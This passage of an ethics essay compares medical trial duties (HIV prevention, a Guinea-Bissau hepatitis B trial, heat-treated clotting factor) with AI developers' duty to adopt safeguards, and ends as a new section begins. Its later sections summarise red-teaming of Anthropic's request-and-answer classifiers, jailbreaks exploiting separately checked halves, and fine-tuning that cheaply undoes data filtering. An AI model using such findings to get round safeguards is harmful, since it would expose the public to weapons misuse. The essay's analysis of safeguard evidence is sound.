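Researchers who test an HIV vaccine have to wait and see who catches HIV. In the meantime, they give everyone in the trial a package of existing protections, called the standard of prevention. *Standard of prevention for infectious diseases' prevention clinical trials during pandemics* (Foláyan, Dubé and Ndembi, 2025) traces how activists got this package expanded from one trial to the next. The package now includes condoms, testing, counselling, sterile injecting equipment, and pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that uninfected people take to avoid infection.

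PrEP was the most contentious addition because it works so well. If 4 in 100 participants would catch HIV each year without it and 1 in 100 with it, researchers would need about four times as many participants to see the same number of infections and judge the vaccine as reliably. Opponents also worried that PrEP might interact with the vaccine, and that free medication might tempt people into a risky trial. Some added that no country yet used PrEP as standard practice.

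The HIV vaccine trial HVTN 505 was already under way when other studies found in 2010 and 2011 that PrEP, a preventive drug, was effective against HIV. The trial's organisers told participants about PrEP and referred those who wanted it to providers, and the manufacturer, Gilead, donated the drug. For a later trial in South Africa, the organisers set up a fund for PrEP. A duty to protect people can therefore arise after an activity has started, and a developer with a model already in use could be in a similar position when a new safeguard proves effective.

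UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, used to ask researchers to provide participants with "state of the art" prevention. In 2021 it changed this to the prevention that the World Health Organization recommends. Slack, Ndebele and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts in UNAIDS ethics guidance and implications for ethics review*, report that critics had called the old standard "infeasible in practice". UNAIDS also wanted to reconcile participants' access to protection with research that would help others at risk. It tightened the exceptions at the same time. Researchers may now depart from the standard only if they have compelling scientific, biological or manufacturing reasons, the people concerned accept the departure, and an ethics committee approves it. A duty on AI developers to use the most advanced safeguard in existence would probably face the same objection as the old standard, and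 a published list of recommended safeguards would be easier to follow and to check.

COVID-19 vaccines raised the question of how quickly the duty takes effect. In November 2020, Pfizer announced that its vaccine was about 95% effective, while many people in its trial were still on placebo. Wendler and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers did not have to vaccinate them at once. Researchers could keep participants on placebo for a short time, or longer if they were at low risk of severe disease, provided the data were valuable, an independent board approved, and participants agreed after hearing about the result. Wendler and colleagues thought people at high risk should generally be offered the vaccine. Haire was stricter, arguing that researchers could answer the remaining questions by comparing vaccines with each other or by following everyone after vaccination. Even on the more permissive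 view, researchers have to show that withholding the vaccine serves a purpose they couldn't achieve more safely.

### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

A 2026 dispute repeated much of the argument over zidovudine. Hepatitis B can pass from mother to child at birth, and about 90% of newborns infected this way become chronic carriers, at high risk of cirrhosis and liver cancer. A vaccine dose within 24 hours of birth prevents 70–95% of these infections. Guinea-Bissau gave its first dose at six weeks, although estimates of chronic infection among adults there ranged from 12% to nearly 20%. It planned to introduce the birth dose by 2028.

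The Bandim Health Project, which runs a research centre in the country, wanted to use the interval for a trial with 14,000 newborns. Half would get the vaccine at birth, and the rest at six weeks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave a Danish university $1.6 million for the trial. The researchers would track deaths, illness and long-term development, as reported in The Independent's *US awards no-bid contract to Denmark scientists studying hepatitis B vaccine*. They accepted that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B, but wanted to know whether giving it at birth, together with two other vaccines, had wider effects on health, since earlier studies had raised questions about a link to higher mortality.

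Guinea-Bissau suspended the trial in January 2026. In February the WHO published its objections in a *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau*. It saw no need for a group without the vaccine and no credible sign of a safety problem that would justify the risk. It thought the trial was unlikely to produce results that could guide policy, because its single-blind design with no placebo was prone to bias. It added that researchers may not withhold proven care because a country lacks resources, and that the plan omitted even minimal protections such as testing mothers and vaccinating the babies of those infected.

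The researchers answered within days. Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) stressed that no child would get fewer vaccines than under national policy, and that half would get one more. The trial would therefore reduce the number of babies exposed to infection from their mothers. Bandim Health Project's *A Statement on Ethical Questions Raised* explained that if a mother tested positive, the researchers would have obligations they might not be able to meet, such as long-term treatment for her and care for her older children. This is a real difficulty but a poor reason not to test, because a researcher who can't treat an infected mother can still vaccinate her baby.

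The physician Vinay Prasad, who was not one of the researchers, defends the trial in *The ethics of a hepatitis B trial in the Guinea Bissau*. He compares it to African trials in which some people got mosquito nets and others did not, because having no net was usual there. But he also says the nets might not have worked, for instance because too few people slept under them. Nobody had a comparable doubt about whether the birth dose prevents hepatitis B. The comparison better fits the vaccine's overall effect on mortality, which the researchers wanted to measure, although the WHO denied that there was enough evidence of a problem to justify the risk.

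The researchers later changed the plan so that they would test mothers before birth, vaccinate the babies of infected mothers and leave those babies out of the trial. UA.News' *Danish university approves hepatitis B study in Guinea-Bissau* reports that an ethics committee at the University of Southern Denmark approved this version, but that four of its members resigned. One of them, Stig Børresen Hansen, compared the trial to a lottery in which the losing children might be infected. In October, Africanews (2026) relayed a report that officials in Guinea-Bissau had approved the trial too. Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) reports that the health minister denied this approval, and that in November the trial was cancelled and police seized a batch of vaccines from the research centre.

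The original plan clearly broke the Helsinki rule, because it left the babies of infected mothers open to a serious and irreversible harm that a cheap vaccine would usually prevent. The revised plan is a harder case. Babies can also catch hepatitis B from relatives and neighbours, so waiting six weeks would still have added some risk, though much less. Paragraph 33 doesn't specify how likely a serious harm has to be before it rules out a trial.

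### The nonworseness claim

The Bandim researchers compared their trial with no trial, and the WHO compared it with vaccinating every baby. The researchers' comparison matters only if the nonworseness claim is true. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's version of the claim, from his work on exploitation and research ethics, is that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them, as long as both sides benefit, both consent, and nobody else is harmed.

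This principle is attractive because a mother in Guinea-Bissau might well prefer a trial that gives her baby a 50% chance of the birth dose to no trial at all. It seems odd to protect her by removing an option she would choose. The principle also looks plausible for AI. Suppose a company could release a medical assistant in a region with few doctors, and the company has a tested checker that catches dangerous drug advice. Without the assistant, 1,000 of its potential users will die of treatable conditions next year. The assistant would prevent 200 of those deaths, but its bad advice would cause 50 others without the checker and only 5 with it.

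| | No release | Release without the checker | Release with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among potential users | 1,000 | 850 | 805 |
| Company's profit | $0 | $2.0 million | $1.9 million |

Releasing the assistant without the checker is better for the company than not releasing it, and it improves each user's chances beforehand, even though some of the 50 people the assistant kills would otherwise have lived. If the company may stay out of the region, the nonworseness claim implies that it may also release the assistant without the checker. Yet 45 more people will then die than with the checker, so that the company can save $100,000, or about $2,200 per additional death. This seems wrong, and it seems little better given that the company could have stayed away.

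The philosopher Joe Horton described a case in 2017 that helps to explain why. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice. Few people think you must give up your arms, so you may do nothing. But it seems wrong to save only one child when you could save the other with no further sacrifice. This is a counterexample to the nonworseness claim, because saving only one leaves neither child worse off than if you had done nothing.

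You may do nothing because a rescue would require a sacrifice. If you are going to make that sacrifice anyway, it is no longer a reason not to save the second child. Your duty is therefore conditional, and you must rescue both children if you rescue either. Likewise, the company may stay out of the region because doing business there would take money and staff, and it has no general duty to do so. That doesn't justify leaving out the checker, because the company would still earn $1.9 million more with the checker than by staying away.

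The two cases are not exactly alike, because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice, whereas the checker costs $100,000. A conditional duty can weaken as the additional cost rises, and if the checker cost more than the assistant could ever earn, we could learn little from Horton's case about what the company should do. But the checker costs only 5% of the profit, so the difference seems unimportant.

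Horton himself was interested in a puzzle that such duties create, which he called the all-or-nothing problem. If a person may save neither child but it is wrong to save only one, it seems to follow that someone who won't save both ought to save neither. A child would then die just so that the rescuer could avoid doing wrong, which is absurd. In the same way, a company unwilling to add the checker would apparently have to withdraw, and 150 more users would die.

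Horton's solution is that what you may do depends on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite that loss as a reason not to save both, so doing nothing is also wrong for you. A company that is ready to enter the market would similarly have no good reason to prefer staying out over entering with the checker. In 2019 Theron Pummer, who has applied conditional duties to charitable giving, proposed another solution, which is that saving only one child is wrong but conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that you are not going to save both.

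Pummer's view doesn't excuse the company on the grounds that it was never going to add the checker, because adding it is the company's own choice. The conditional permission is more useful to other people. A government that can't make the company add the checker might reasonably prefer the assistant as it is to no assistant, and still hold that the company is acting wrongly. The two judgments are compatible because one is about the government's options and the other is about the company's.

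So far, the people at risk have also been the people who benefit, as in a medical trial. Misuse often harms people who don't benefit. Suppose a few users want to poison someone and ask the assistant which drug combinations are deadly. Without the checker, the assistant helps them kill 10 people who never used it. With the checker, 1 such person dies. If the company doesn't release the assistant, none of them die. For these people, release without the checker is worse than no release, and they never agreed to the risk. The nonworseness claim therefore doesn't apply here, even if every objection above fails.

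The company could instead argue that 860 total deaths are still better than 1,000. But that means arguing that some people's gains outweigh other people's losses, which is much more controversial than claiming that nobody loses. Comparing totals also favours the checker, since the total would then be 806. The nonworseness claim doesn't help the company that left out its weapons filter either, because that filter mostly protects people who aren't users.

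### Whether a strict rule drives sponsors away

Defenders of the less protected option can accept all this and still object to enforcing it. If a rule forbids cheap trials, sponsors may run no trials at all, leaving participants without whatever protection the trials would have given them. Likewise, a developer might withdraw its assistant instead of paying for the checker.

This depends on how likely withdrawal is. Suppose that without a strict rule the company would release the assistant unprotected, and that with the rule it would add the checker with probability p and otherwise withdraw. The expected number of deaths among users under the rule is then 805p + 1,000(1 − p), which is below the 850 expected without it if p is greater than about 0.77. The rule is therefore better for users unless the chance of withdrawal is above about 23%. Counting the people whom poisoners would kill raises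 this limit to about 28%. A company would probably rarely give up $1.9 million to avoid spending $100,000, though it might if the checker were much more expensive.

The medical cases provide limited evidence on whether sponsors leave when they are expected to provide proven protection. After critics attacked the zidovudine trials, sponsors kept studying short courses, and a trial without placebos produced useful results. The organisers of HIV vaccine trials found money and donated drugs for PrEP. In Guinea-Bissau, the researchers responded to criticism by adding tests for mothers, and the whole project ended only later. But these sponsors were mostly public agencies and universities, and companies may be quicker to leave.

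The cancellation in Guinea-Bissau also shows that withdrawing a trial can harm the people it would have enrolled. Roughly 7,000 babies would have received a birth dose in the trial, and some of them may now have to wait until they are six weeks old. They could still get it at birth, though, if the government introduces the dose in time. According to Graphic Online, the WHO's representative in the country said that officials were considering introducing it in the first quarter of 2027. If they do, far more babies will get it than the trial would have covered. The Bandim researchers and Prasad both treated the lack of a birth dose as fixed, but the government could bring its introduction forward.

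Even if withdrawal is likely, it matters who makes the argument. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the example of a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that the child will not be with her parents unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. A friend of the parents could give the same advice without embarrassment, but the kidnapper can't, because he is the one who will keep the child if they don't pay. Similarly, a regulator may have to consider a developer's threat to withdraw when deciding how strict to be, but the developer can't use that threat to justify leaving out the checker unless it really couldn't afford it.

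### Where the analogy breaks

Participants in a trial consent to it, or their parents do. Wendler and colleagues relied heavily on consent, along with independent review, when they defended keeping some people on placebo. People who use a chatbot accept its terms of service, but they seldom learn which tested safeguards the developer left out, and the victims of misuse don't consent at all. A developer without consent seems to have less freedom than a researcher, even though it has promised nothing to anyone in particular. Under paragraph 9 of the Declaration, researchers remain responsible for protecting participants even after those participants have consented, so a lack of consent can hardly shift responsibility to the people at risk.

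A trial also has a defined group of participants. The Bandim researchers could have tested each mother, followed each child, and later offered the vaccine to the children who went without it. A developer often doesn't know who its users are or whom they might harm. It can't always match a safeguard to the person who needs it, and it may have to refuse thousands of harmless questions to avoid answering one dangerous one. But a developer that hosts its own model can protect every user at once by changing its servers, which is much easier than taking a vaccine to villages within a day of each birth.

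Researchers withhold protection from one group to learn something, and the exception in paragraph 33 exists because good comparisons can save other people later. A company that releases a model without its filter usually isn't trying to learn anything, and if it is unsure whether the filter works, it can generally run tests before release. A short experiment in which some users get a new filter and others keep the old one may be an exception. But a developer that leaves out a safeguard to save money doesn't have the researcher's reason for withholding protection.

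The most serious difference is that researchers have already accepted a duty of care. They work under the Declaration and under ethics committees that can refuse approval. Developers have no comparable shared code. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to paragraph 33 therefore has to show that the developer owes its users a similar duty, or point to the harm its product does. The conditional duty does not require such a relationship. The rescuer in Horton's example is a stranger to both children, and it is still wrong for her to save only one when she could save both.

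## How much proof makes a safeguard obligatory

Both sides of the hepatitis B dispute agreed that a vaccine dose at birth prevents infection. Few AI safeguards have such strong evidence, so a developer that leaves one out can often truthfully say that nobody is sure it works. The strength of this defence depends on what kind of doubt remains and whether the developer is trying to resolve it.

### Efficacy, effectiveness and equipoise

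Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, how well a treatment works under controlled conditions, from effectiveness, how well it works in ordinary use. For example, about 2% of couples who use condoms perfectly for a year have a pregnancy, but about 13% of typical American couples who rely on them do, because people use them late or not every time. A manufacturer that quoted only the 2% figure would mislead most of its customers.

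Proving that a safeguard works requires testing it in conditions close to real use, so efficacy in controlled tests isn't enough. The reasons a safeguard does worse in use than in tests vary. With condoms, one reason is that people forget to use them. A filter on a developer's own servers avoids that problem because it checks every request, but it may still do worse in use, mainly because some users try to defeat it.

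In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman gave what became the standard account of when doubt permits doctors to withhold a treatment. A doctor should give each patient the best treatment she knows of, so it seems that she may choose between two treatments at random only if she has no preference. Freedman called this state theoretical equipoise. It is too fragile to be useful, because one striking recovery could give the doctor a preference, and she would then have to abandon the trial long before it produced meaningful results.

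Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor who prefers drug A may then enrol her patients in a trial where some get drug B, because she knows that competent colleagues prefer B. The trial must be able to settle the disagreement. Once the experts agree, doctors may no longer withhold the better treatment.

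If this account applies to AI developers, a company can't rely on its own doubts about a filter that informed people elsewhere think works. It also can't rely on a real disagreement while doing nothing to resolve it. Freedman allowed doctors to withhold a treatment on the condition that they did so as part of a trial that would resolve the doubt, and a developer that cites uncertainty but runs no tests doesn't meet that condition.

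Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected in 2003 that equipoise confuses research with treatment. They argued that a researcher isn't acting as the participants' doctor, and so owes them protection from exploitation and excessive risk but not the best available care. A developer isn't its users' doctor either, so the objection has some force here. But Miller and Brody wanted to give researchers more freedom because research produces valuable knowledge, and a developer that tests nothing can hardly claim that freedom.

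A more serious difficulty is that experts can be slow to accept evidence, or have an interest in not accepting it. Many of the people who understand AI classifiers best work for companies that would have to pay for them. Haemophilia specialists had a somewhat similar problem in the 1980s, when the evidence cast doubt on their own established practice.

### Heat treatment of clotting factor

People with haemophilia A lack factor VIII, a protein that helps blood clot. From the 1970s, many used factor VIII concentrates. Manufacturers made these by pooling plasma from thousands of donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. Doctors had known since the 1940s that blood could transmit hepatitis. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), it was apparent from the mid-1970s that another form of hepatitis, later named hepatitis C, caused most cases after transfusions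 and might have serious long-term effects.

Heat inactivates many viruses but also damages factor VIII. In 1981 the German company Behringwerke obtained a licence in West Germany for a factor VIII concentrate that it had heated to reduce the risk of hepatitis. The evidence came from small studies, and the process destroyed much of the clotting factor, which made the product expensive. Another manufacturer could reasonably have hesitated to copy the process at once. Not working on a process of its own seems harder to justify, since its product was already known to cause hepatitis, which was sometimes fatal.

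By 1983, AIDS was a second reason to heat the concentrates. American doctors had reported AIDS in people with haemophilia in July 1982, and the Infected Blood Inquiry found that by the middle of that year it was apparent that blood products might transmit the cause. In March 1983, American regulators licensed a heated concentrate made by Baxter, again to protect against hepatitis. Nobody could yet test whether heating prevented AIDS, because scientists had not agreed on what caused it. But an agent that spread through blood was quite likely to be a virus, and the heated product was still useful against hepatitis if this guess was wrong.

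Laboratory studies in autumn 1984 showed that heating inactivated the AIDS virus. That October the National Hemophilia Foundation in the United States advised doctors to strongly consider switching to heated concentrates, while warning that these had not been proven to protect patients against AIDS. It evidently did not think doctors should wait for that proof.

Some suppliers kept selling untreated product. Cutter Biological, owned by the German company Bayer, introduced a heated concentrate in the United States in February 1984. A *New York Times* investigation in 2003 found that Cutter kept selling the unheated version in Asia and Latin America for more than a year. Company documents mentioned stocks of the older product that the company wanted to use up, and fixed-price contracts that were more profitable to fill with it because it was cheaper to make. Bayer responded that some customers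 had doubted the new product, that some countries had been slow to approve it, and that plasma was in short supply.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) also continued to supply unheated concentrate into 1985. According to the inquiry, clinicians at Treloar's, a school for disabled children with its own haemophilia centre, examined pupils for signs of AIDS from February 1983. They therefore took the risk seriously, but they did not change the treatment. In November 1984 they switched to heated commercial concentrate but kept using unheated NHS concentrate alongside it. Of the 122 pupils with haemophilia who attended between 1970 and 1987, only about 30 are still alive. Nationwide, around 1,250 people with bleeding disorders caught HIV, including about 380 children, and three quarters of the 1,250 have died.

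The inquiry concluded that Britain could largely, though not entirely, have avoided the infected blood disaster. This finding covers much more than heat treatment. The inquiry also criticised Britain's failure to produce enough of its own blood products, delays in screening donors, and doctors who gave commercial concentrates to young children. Staff at Treloar's used concentrates heavily and did not tell parents about the risk of infection. Using less concentrate and warning families would have required neither new technology nor proof that heating worked.

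The inquiry also blamed "clinical freedom", the idea that doctors should each do what they believe is right for the patient. This idea let doctors keep unsafe practices and made health officials reluctant to issue advice. That makes it harder to use expert disagreement to decide when a safeguard becomes obligatory. Freedman had honest disagreement in mind, but doctors may go on disagreeing because nobody has made them confront the evidence.

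### The case for waiting

Waiting for full proof means continuing with the existing option, though it can easily seem like doing nothing. Haemophilia patients injected either heated or unheated concentrate, and no trial had shown that the unheated kind, which doctors were already using, was safe from AIDS. Any infections that heating would have prevented during the wait were a harm of waiting, even though nobody could have said at the time which patients would be infected.

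There was still a real case for caution. Heating destroyed some of the factor VIII, so manufacturers needed more plasma for each dose, and Britain already depended on imports. Patients who go without factor VIII can bleed to death or lose the use of their joints. Doctors also worried that heating might alter the protein and cause patients to develop inhibitors, antibodies that stop factor VIII from working. Something like this happened around 1990, when inhibitors rose unexpectedly among patients in the Netherlands and Belgium who had switched to a new pasteurised concentrate.

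Heating didn't always work, either. Early heated concentrates still gave some patients hepatitis C, and in 1986 Armour, another manufacturer, withdrew a heated product from Britain after people who had used it caught HIV. Manufacturers heated their products at different temperatures, for different lengths of time, and in wet or dry form, so good evidence for one firm's process was only weak evidence for another's.

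Whether to wait for a trial depends on uncertain estimates. Suppose that 1,000 patients use an unheated concentrate, that 10 of them catch a fatal virus each month, and that experts think there is a 50% chance that heating would prevent all these infections. Waiting a year for a trial would lead to 0.5 × 10 × 12 = 60 more expected infections than switching now. If switching now would give 20 patients inhibitors, it would still be better to switch, even if inhibitors were as bad as the virus. If only 2 patients caught the virus each month, waiting would lead to 12 more expected infections, and on the same assumption it would be better to wait.

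The argument for caution can succeed, but only if it is based on an estimate of what happens during the wait. It also rarely justifies waiting in every case. Doctors who were worried about inhibitors could have given heated concentrate first to young children who had received few earlier doses and were less likely to be infected already, and watched them closely. Similarly, a developer that fears a new filter will block too many legitimate questions can switch it on for a small share of traffic.

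### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Anthropic published the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. Its researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about what a model may discuss, and used it to generate artificial conversations. They trained two classifiers on these conversations, one to check requests and the other to check answers. By Anthropic's measurements, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest, someone still found one universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

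This design evaluated requests and answers separately, so it could miss a harmful conversation if each half looked harmless. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, evaluates each answer together with the request. A first check that uses little compute escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

To test the new system, Anthropic recruited people to try to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the results. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers found one in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design.

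This shows that the new system is hard to break, but it is weaker evidence of an improvement over the old one. At the old rate, the testers would have expected to find 198/695 × 13 ≈ 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Testers learn from each other, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

Whether testing finds a jailbreak also depends on who is attacking. Contest testers found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but more expert attackers outside the contest did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final version may be more resistant, or those attackers may not yet have spent as long on it.

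Evidence about ordinary use mostly concerns the burden on users. Anthropic measured how often the final system would refuse queries in a "shadow deployment", in which a classifier marks what it would block without affecting the conversation. The improvement may be smaller than in the company's headline figures, because the older design refused only 0.073% of queries when researchers rebuilt it for a direct comparison, against 0.05% for the new one. The reduction in extra computing is much larger, since the new system needs only 3.5% of what the rebuilt one did. We can't tell from either figure how many real attackers the classifiers would stop, because nobody knows how many there were.

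There is little independent evidence. The researchers thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but they don't report those results separately. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that even defences like these fall to jailbreaks that take little effort to find. Rathi works at Anthropic, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival, but they cite other people's attacks and did not test the classifiers themselves.

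Anthropic uses the new system to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI has described a similar system in which a fast classifier flags conversations about dangerous subjects, such as biology, and passes them to a classifier that uses more computing power. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported filters on requests sent to the model through the company's API. At least three frontier developers have used some form of screening, so it is hard to argue that the technique is impractical on hosted models. Only Anthropic's version comes with test results this detailed, so we can't assume that all three work equally well.

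### Filtering biology out of training data

Classifiers can't protect downloaded copies, so developers of open-weight models have more reason to want safeguards built into the model itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without dangerous biology material would continue to lack that knowledge. Most of the researchers worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, not at a company with a product to defend.

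The filter starts with a list of suspicious terms. In the full version, a small language model classifies each document that contains at least two of the terms as one to keep or remove. The more drastic version removes all such documents, 8.42% of the main training text, without this step. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text, and tested them on questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing scores 25%, so they used a stricter format without visible choices. On that format, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

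The most important result for open-weight models was that the filtered models resisted learning the missing subject, even when the researchers deliberately trained them on it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The best safeguards that developers add after training lasted less than a tenth as long. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Other studies have found that removing toxic text doesn't reliably make a model harder to misuse.

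Later tests support some of this. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, and found that the effect grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out whole documents reduced the model's grasp of medical text as much as a 30-fold cut in training compute would have, while filtering out individual tokens matched a cut of about 7,000-fold. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medical text and confirmed that filtering has a more lasting effect than removing knowledge after training. Actively suppressing the knowledge during training had a more lasting effect still. Their one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

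Two other studies are less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral tasks and hardly affected their performance on others. But most of the loss was on a single family of viruses, and further training reversed it for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom also work at the UK AI Security Institute, call the method moderately effective but not durable. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in a few small runs and dispute that filtering itself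 explains their resistance to tampering.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had accepted that computing wouldn't be much of an obstacle, but thought obtaining the data would be a greater one. The fairly harmless test questions and texts they used had cost over $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the filter stops people who lack the expertise to collect such data, but does little against a well-organised group.

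There is good evidence that filtering reduces what a model knows, at least in small models, but experts still disagree about how long the protection lasts. Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models, describes reducing dangerous knowledge in this way as "an active research question rather than an established solution" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. That fairly describes a field in equipoise, and the company says it is researching the question, as Freedman's condition would require.

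Many developers have adopted filtering without waiting for an answer. Maiwald and colleagues call it one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, and Rathi and Radford say most frontier developers do some basic filtering. But in 2025 *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the original research, pointed out that none of the developers who reported filtering had described their method, the amount of data removed, or the effect. A company can therefore truthfully say it filters its data while doing much less than the researchers did.

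### Why AI safeguards are harder to prove

A safeguard's test results may become less reliable after publication, because people who want to misuse a model can read them and look for a way around the safeguard. Manufacturers that heated blood products to inactivate HIV did not face this problem. Anthropic's first classifiers did well until testers learned to exploit the fact that they checked requests and answers separately. A developer that relies on last year's test therefore needs to keep attacking its own system, or let others do so.

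Doctors could also count infections, whereas the worst harms from AI are too rare to count. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would happen once every 20 years on average without a filter, and the filter would prevent 90% of such attacks. The chance of no attack in ten years would be about 61% without the filter and 95% with it. Ten years without an attack would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely with a working filter as with a useless one. It makes no sense to wait for such weak evidence when an attack in the meantime could be a catastrophe.

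Researchers measure substitutes for actual harm, such as answers to test questions. Substitutes have misled doctors before. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. A filter that lowers a model's test score is unlikely to cause weapons attacks, but it could prevent fewer of them than we would expect from the score.

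Results may also fail to carry over from one model to another. Anthropic fits its first check to a particular Claude model, so another developer would have to train and test its own version. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were far less capable than the best models of 2026, and a stronger model might work out what the filter removed. As with heated concentrates, a rival's success is a good reason to build and test a similar safeguard, but not to assume it will work.

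Finally, developers often test themselves. They choose the questions and the attackers, and they decide what to publish. OpenAI has reported that the monitoring it added after the Hugging Face breach would have raised an early alert, but it was judging its own system against an attack it had already studied. Such evidence has some value, particularly when a company publishes unflattering results, as Anthropic did about the expert attackers. But the developer also controls how much the evidence can improve. If a developer refuses to let outsiders test a safeguard and then leaves it out because nobody has tested it independently, the developer is responsible for that lack of testing.

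### Perfection is impossible and unnecessary

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version of the claim that no guardrail can be perfect. It rejects the conclusion a developer might draw, that no guardrail will ever be fully proven. The paper calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy.

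The main step in the proof is to turn a guard that never makes a mistake into an algorithm that decides whether any given text is forbidden. The algorithm searches for a prompt that can produce the text, gives both to the guard, and returns the guard's verdict. For some policies, no such algorithm can exist. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, and for similar reasons none can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever do something harmful. A policy against all harmful programs therefore can't have a guard that never makes a mistake.

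Every guard for such a policy will also make infinitely many mistakes. If there were only finitely many, an engineer could list and correct them all, producing an exact guard, which can't exist. But almost all of the mistakes might concern texts that nobody would ever write, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. A guard could therefore still catch nearly every dangerous request that people actually make.

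They consider it an ethical failure to make a general promise of perfection, and a moral failure to use the impossibility of perfection to avoid responsibility. They recommend replacing the rule that a model must never produce certain harmful content with a stated tolerated error rate, the conditions of use, and the kind of attacker the system has to withstand. These terms also better define what "proven" should mean for a developer. If a filter stops all but the most expert attackers, the developer knows its limit and can decide what else is needed against those experts. Some narrower rules can be enforced exactly. For example, a monitor that observes every action of an AI agent and can stop each one could completely prevent the actions on a fixed list.

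### A graded rule

It makes more sense for a developer's duty to use a safeguard to grow with the evidence that it works than to depend on a fixed standard at either extreme. Developers would never have to use any safeguard if perfect proof were necessary, and they would have to use every safeguard that anyone proposed if a plausible idea were enough.

| Evidence that the safeguard works | What the developer owes | Clotting factor | AI safeguards |
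|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible mechanism and small studies | To test it, and to adopt it if that costs very little | Heating against hepatitis in 1981 | Suppressing knowledge during training |
| Good tests that leave experts divided about how well it protects people | To adopt it if it is cheap and unlikely to do harm, and otherwise to help settle the question | Heating against AIDS in 1983 | Filtering dangerous biology from training data |
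| Strong direct tests but little evidence from ordinary use | To adopt it unless the burden is heavy, and to keep testing it | Heating against AIDS in late 1984 | Classifiers on a hosted model |
| Repeated independent tests and good results in ordinary use | To adopt it, with doubt no longer a defence | The better heated concentrates by the late 1980s | Neither classifiers nor data filtering so far |

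Cheap safeguards are worth adopting on weak evidence for the same reason as in the haemophilia calculation. If a safeguard would prevent harm worth H and has a probability p of working, using it prevents an expected harm of pH. When the cost and side effects are small compared with H, even a fairly low p is enough to justify using it. When they are large, the developer has more reason to run a test first, but should wait no longer than the test requires.

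This rule counts against the company in the opening case. If its weapons filter resembles Anthropic's, the filter costs little to run and has done well in direct tests. The company could reasonably say that it doesn't know how many attacks the filter would prevent. But it could learn more by running the filter than by leaving it off, and if the filter blocked too many harmless questions, the company could adjust it within days.

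A developer of open-weight models has to decide on safeguards before release, so it has reason to act on weaker evidence than a company that hosts its own model. The main objection to filtering, that it also takes useful knowledge away from honest biologists, is weaker if Maiwald and colleagues' results carry over, because a biologist with the right data could then restore that knowledge for less than $100. The same low price would also make the filter a poor defence against a capable attacker.

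## How much cost justifies going without a safeguard

A developer may not be obliged to pay for a safeguard even if it is proven to work. A company could stop most misuse of its model by having an expert read every answer before the user sees it, but hardly anyone thinks it must. Courts have long had to decide when a precaution costs too much, and American and British judges arrived at different tests within three years of each other.

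### Two tests

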